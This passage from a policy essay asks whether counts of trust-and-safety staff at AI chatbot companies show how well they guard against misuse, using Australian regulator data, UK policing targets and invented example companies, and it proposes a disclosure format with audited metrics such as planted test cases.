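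The weakest premise is that headcount gives early warning. Cuts do often come before visible harm, but a falling headcount gives early warning only if someone has to publish the figure regularly. Otherwise, outsiders may not see the cuts either. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI systems, points out that companies can shrink or move their internal governance teams "with little visibility to the outside world". When many of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers left in 2024, the public learned how many from a former colleague's estimate, reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024).

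Outcomes are hard to observe, but outsiders can ask about measures other than headcount, such as how long cases wait or how many hidden test cases the staff catch.

### What four staff counts revealed

The Australian figures allow a small test of whether staff numbers correlate with safeguards. The table counts reports that each company confirmed as violations of its rules on child abuse material, pornography or self-harm between July and September 2025.

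| Company | Trust and safety staff | Confirmed reports | Gaps in checking prompts and outputs | Directed users to help when prompts mentioned self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | 5,333 | None listed | Yes |
| Chai | 6.5 | 540 | Outputs | No |
| Chub AI | 0 | 47 | Both | No |
| Nomi | 0 | 4 | Both | No |

On these measures, the company with the most trust and safety staff had the best safeguards, and the two with none had the worst. This gives some support for using headcount as a measure, but Character.AI is also the largest of the four companies, and a larger company may have both more trust and safety staff and better software.

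The pattern does not hold for child abuse material. Chub AI, with no dedicated staff, told the regulator that when it detected abuse images in prompts, it reported them to the authorities and deleted the accounts. Chai, with 6.5 staff, did not state that it reported such material to anyone. When Character.AI found abuse material in prompts, it reported known material to NCMEC but not new material. These differences come from each company's decisions, and hiring more staff would not necessarily have changed them.

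The companies' later improvements included age checks, better reporting tools and limits on who could chat. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. eSafety does not list hiring more staff among the changes.

### Four objections

Companies can choose whom to count as trust and safety staff. Nomi counted none of its seven employees because nobody did the work full-time, but it told the regulator that they spent time on it. If each of the seven spent a fifth of the week on safety, Nomi would have had 1.4 full-time equivalents instead of zero. Character.AI's count of 37 included five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, while Chai's count of 6.5 included engineers who spent up to 40% of theirs.

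The best reply is that a regulator can write the definition and keep it the same from year to year, so that even a somewhat arbitrary definition gives a usable trend. This works for compulsory figures, but not for a voluntary statement such as Anthropic's "hundreds", whose definition is unknown.

Automation raises a different difficulty. Better software lets fewer people do the same work, so a falling headcount may be good news.

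Defenders of headcount can answer that automation removes some jobs and makes others more important. If Larkfield replaces 100 reviewers with software, it needs people who can measure what the software misses. A count by function would show whether it kept them. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that total headcount alone is a poor measure.

Headcount also doesn't measure a team's skill or authority. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the public documents of 16 companies with promises they had made to the US government, including one to empower trust and safety teams. To pass on that promise, a company had to name such a team and show in its documents that the team had authority to deal with risks or adequate resources. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller chatbot developer, passed. Their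 documents described trust and safety assessments before a model's launch and teams that could use a full range of tools against malicious users.

OpenAI had the highest overall score but failed this test. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, so a fail means they found no adequate public evidence. OpenAI's team may still have been strong. Fourteen of the 16 companies failed, which suggests that authority is harder to document than most of the other promises.

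Inflection's case supports publishing a team's size along with its powers. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, months before the study's cut-off, and a document about a team's powers can stay online after the people have left. But headcount alone is not enough, because a company with 300 powerless reviewers would still look excellent on that measure.

The last objection is Goodhart's law, usually stated as the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. People judged by a number look for the easiest way to improve it, which may have little to do with what the number was supposed to represent.

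Suppose a law required Larkfield to raise its trust and safety headcount, including vendor staff, from 300 to 320. Adding 20 labellers at the rate OpenAI paid Sama would cost about $500,000 a year, while adding 20 employees at the rates estimated for a 100-person American team would cost about $12 million. Larkfield would probably add the labellers, even if it badly needed investigators.

Something similar seems to have happened to the British police. The previous government tied a grant to the number of officers each force employed, so a force that had to save money could cut civilian staff and give their jobs to officers. In January 2026 the Home Secretary told the House of Commons that the results were "perverse", with 12,000 officers in support roles, about 250 of them in human resources (Parallel Parliament (2026)). A written statement on the UK Parliament site makes the milder claim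 that the grant had "in some cases" encouraged forces to put a higher share of officers in back-office roles.

The evidence is limited because ministers were criticising their political opponents and gave no figure from before the grant for comparison, and some desk jobs may need a police officer's experience. But it is easy to see how the incentive worked, and the government took the problem seriously enough to drop the overall headcount target.

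The government then set another staffing target, this time only for neighbourhood policing. It reported 3,814 extra people in the first year against a goal of 3,000, according to Police Professional's *Home Office hails officer redeployment after neighbourhood policing boost*. More than 12,000 officers were still in support roles. The narrower target rules out the crudest padding, because an officer in human resources doesn't count towards it. But who qualifies is already a little unclear. The Home Secretary spoke of 13,000 more neighbourhood "officers" by the end of the Parliament, while the later report refers to "personnel", which can include people without full police powers.

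Headcount is easier to fake than some of the alternatives, although Goodhart's law applies to them all. A developer can pad its staff list by giving a few employees new job titles, but it usually needs better detection to catch more of an auditor's hidden test cases.

### Three invented companies

Ashdown has 300 reviewers, but they have no way to block a product. Birchall has 30 specialists with excellent tools and a veto over launches. Corran had 200 staff last year and has 100 now, after improving its classifiers.

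Suppose two companies, Ashdown and Birchall, each build an image editor that will undress real people on request. Ashdown has 300 reviewers and would rank far ahead of Birchall by headcount. Its reviewers object to the launch, but the company goes ahead, and users make 40 million such images in a year. If each reviewer spends 26 hours a week on review and each image takes a minute, the whole team can check about 24 million images in that year, with no time left for anything else. Birchall's specialists block the launch until engineers add a filter that refuses 99% of these requests. Users get 400,000 images through, which 30 people could check in about nine weeks.

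The smaller team isn't better at everything. Birchall's 30 people have 780 hours a week for review. If the company receives 20,000 appeals a week and promises that a person will spend ten minutes on each, it needs more than 3,300 hours. An outsider who knows the headcount can tell that the company can't keep that promise. Headcount is most informative for checks like this, because it limits how much human attention a company can give, though it doesn't measure how well the company uses that attention.

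Corran's cut has at least two possible explanations. The new classifiers may catch 85% of dangerous conversations instead of 70% and send reviewers fewer false alarms, so half the staff can do a better job. Or Corran may have raised the threshold for human review to save money, and now catches only 50%. The staffing figures are the same in both cases, so an outsider can infer only that Corran has half as much reviewer time as before, and should ask what replaced the lost hours.

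| Company | What headcount alone supports | What it leaves open | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashdown | It can review a lot of material by hand | Whether leaders follow staff advice | A record of rejected recommendations |
| Birchall | It can't review a lot of material by hand | Whether it needs to | Detection rate and waiting times |
| Corran | Human attention has halved | Whether protection rose or fell | Detection rates before and after the cut |

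### A minimum, a warning, a comparison or a target

Even without knowing the ideal team size, a minimum headcount is defensible where the work requires someone to be present. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five people, so xAI's team of two or three could not have done it in 2025, however talented they were. The minimum should apply to a particular function, such as responding to urgent threats to life, because otherwise Larkfield could meet it with five labellers.

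The minimum also has to depend on the size and risk of the service. Five people would be most of Nomi's workforce, and a company that small might do better to share an on-call service with others. Meeting the minimum also does not prove that a team is large enough. Five people may be enough to answer an alert on a Sunday night but far too few to handle the week's appeals.

Headcount also works as a warning signal if companies publish it regularly, by function and under a fixed definition. A false alarm does little harm, because Corran can answer the regulator's letter with test results if its classifiers really did improve. An unnoticed cut, however, may leave users exposed for months. The European Commission used X's falling moderator numbers this way when it asked the company to explain them.

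A regulator that looks only for falls in headcount would miss two problems. Headcount can stay level while the work multiplies, as would have happened to any appeals team of fixed size at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. It can also stay level when half of an 80-person team leaves and 40 beginners replace them. A regulator should therefore track turnover and the number of staff relative to workload.

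Headcount is mostly a poor way to compare companies. Character.AI had 144 reports per safety worker and Chai had 83, so Chai looks better staffed, although it had weaker safeguards. The number of reports depends on how many users a company has and how easy it makes reporting, and Chai has since upgraded its reporting system. Averages across companies are even less informative. Mentat notes that the 3.4% credited to Olson makes the companies with the smallest teams look better staffed than they are, because it combines them with companies that have much larger teams. Outsiders can learn much from headcount only when there is an extreme gap between companies doing similar work. xAI had three people when its rivals had dozens, which was a good reason to investigate even without an exact count.

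Regulators should reject total headcount as a target. It gives companies a reason to hire the cheapest people who qualify and to keep people in jobs that software could do better. Queensland's nurse-to-patient ratios worked, but most misuse work lacks the features that made them practical. A narrow, temporary target could still make sense. For example, if a regulator found that Larkfield had nobody who could assess threats in French, it could reasonably order the company to hire two people who can.

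### Alternatives to headcount

Some substitutes for headcount can be measured without the company's cooperation. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* calculates the share of companies' research publications that concern safety, but calls the link between that share and what matters dubious. The link is even weaker for misuse work, because investigations lead to bans and rarely to published papers.

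Job advertisements are another public source. Epoch AI found that the share of openings in sales and related work rose over a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. This is useful evidence of where the companies were growing, but it doesn't mean they were hiring fewer safety staff. If a company goes from 100 openings with 10 in safety to 300 with 20 in safety, the safety share falls by a third while the number of safety openings doubles.

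The other measures need the company's own records, and each has a weakness.

| Measure | What it adds to headcount | How a company could improve the figure without improving safety |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog and response time | Whether the team keeps up with its work | Flag fewer cases or close them hastily |
| Errors found on appeal | How often the company punishes the wrong people | Make appeals harder to file |
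| Round-the-clock cover | Whether anyone can act at night | Put someone untrained on duty |
| Vacancies and turnover | Loss of experience that a stable total hides | Withdraw advertisements for unfilled jobs |
| Detection rate for planted cases | How many dangerous conversations the company misses | Learn to recognise the test cases |
| Reporting lines and rejected advice | Whether the team has authority | Discourage staff from putting advice in writing |

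Planted cases come closest to measuring what the public wants to know. If an auditor submits them through ordinary accounts, they test the software and people together, so Corran wouldn't score worse for replacing reviewers with a better classifier.

The sample has to be large enough to detect a change in the catch rate. If a company catches 160 of 200 planted cases, its catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. An auditor needs about 300 cases in each period to have a good chance of noticing a fall from 80% to 70%. At half an hour per case, reviewing 300 cases would take 150 hours, or about six weeks of one reviewer's time.

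Planted cases work badly for some harms. An auditor can't lawfully create child abuse images for a test in most countries, and would have to use harmless pictures that the company's systems treat as known abuse material. The auditor may also be wrong about how terrorists behave, so a company could catch every planted case and still miss a real attacker.

Companies' own answers about whether they have round-the-clock cover are hard to use. The Future of Life Institute asked developers whether they had a formal emergency plan with a named commander and a 24-hour duty roster. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked every item on the list and still received a D− overall for safety. OpenAI ticked none but described response leads and on-call rotations, while Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies. An unannounced test with a simulated emergency at 3 a.m. on a Sunday would be more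 informative than any of these replies.

Reporting lines are easier to check than headcount because companies write them down. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards against the most severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's rule that its leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", under the oversight of a board committee. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. It also says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a launch without executives' agreement.

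Giving safety staff an absolute veto also has drawbacks, since they can be wrong and somebody has to weigh the harm of refusing useful requests. A company that leaves the final decision to its executives could at least report how often they reject the staff's advice. The figure would be hard to interpret on its own, because zero rejections may mean that executives take the advice or that staff have stopped giving it.

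### A model disclosure

A useful disclosure would fit on a page and show the number of staff in each function alongside their work and results. Larkfield's disclosure for one quarter might look like this, with vendor staff shown separately and everyone counted in full-time equivalents.

| Function | Employees | Vendor staff | Workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 10 | 0 | 6 rules revised | Half completed within 12 days of staff finding the gap |
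| Detection engineering, data and product | 30 | 60 | 300 planted cases | 234 caught (78%) |
| Enforcement and appeals | 10 | 150 | 240,000 reviews and 60,000 appeals | 90% of appeals answered within 5 days; 4% of sampled bans wrong |
| Threat investigation | 6 | 0 | 70 cases | 12 open for more than 30 days |
| Child safety | 4 | 10 | 5,000 flagged files | 95% reviewed within 24 hours |
| Legal response and referrals | 5 | 0 | 40 referrals recommended | 31 made, 9 rejected by executives |

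Readers can check some of the figures in this table against each other. The 160 people in enforcement and appeals have about 54,000 hours for review in a quarter, or roughly 11 minutes for each of the 300,000 cases, which is plausible. If Larkfield reported the same work with 16 people, the average would be about one minute per case, which would need explaining.

In a few lines below the table, Larkfield would give turnover and vacancies for each function, the hours when nobody was on duty for urgent threats, and the person each team reports to. It would also give the number of launches the staff had opposed and how many of those went ahead. It would have to declare any change in its thresholds for human review.

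The definitions need to be just as short:

- Full-time equivalents are hours worked on misuse during the whole quarter, divided by full-time hours. This prevents a company from hiring people for the day of the count.
- Employees include those of any company in the same group.
- Each person's hours appear under one function only, so the rows add up to the total.
- A review is one person's decision on one account or file, however many messages it involves.
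- A rejected recommendation is any written advice that someone outside the team declined to follow.

Wang and colleagues recommend that public commitments be precise, fit the company's role and allow outsiders to verify them. An outsider could verify a disclosure like Larkfield's only with access to the records behind it. An auditor could compare the hours with payroll and contractors' invoices, recheck a random sample of bans and run the planted tests. The regulator should choose the auditor, even if the company pays, since a company that can replace a strict auditor has some control over the result.

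Australia already has much of the legal power needed to track developers over time, since eSafety can require regular reports as well as single ones. If it asked the same questions each time, the answers could be compared from one report to the next. In Europe, the yearly audits that ChatGPT will face under the Digital Services Act could cover the same questions.

One drawback is the risk to users' privacy. Auditors who recheck bans have to read real conversations, so they should work inside the company's systems, see no names and take no copies. Planted cases help because they involve no real users. Publishing small numbers can also reveal who someone is. If Larkfield made one referral in a small country, publishing that figure by country could identify the user to neighbours who had seen the police arrive.

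Attackers would also read the disclosure, and it would help them to know that Larkfield has one expert on nerve agents or that nobody watches for cyberattacks on Saturday nights. The public version should therefore combine staff counts for the rarest specialisms and give detection rates only for broad groups of harm, while the regulator receives the omitted details. A company could abuse this exception to hide ordinary understaffing, so the auditor should have to approve each omission.

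Preparing and auditing the figures would be a modest expense for a frontier developer. If the preparation took two full-time employees, it would cost about $1.2 million a year at the rates estimated earlier, plus the auditor's fee. That would be unreasonable for a company with seven staff, so California's $500 million revenue threshold for its heavier duties would be a sensible starting point for deciding which companies to include.

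Larkfield could still game the figures by splitting difficult cases into several easy ones to show more reviews, or by moving its best people to whatever the auditor tests. Changing the planted cases every quarter would make this harder, and so would pairing the figures, because a trick that improves one often worsens another. For example, if Larkfield flags fewer conversations to shorten its backlog, it should catch fewer planted cases.
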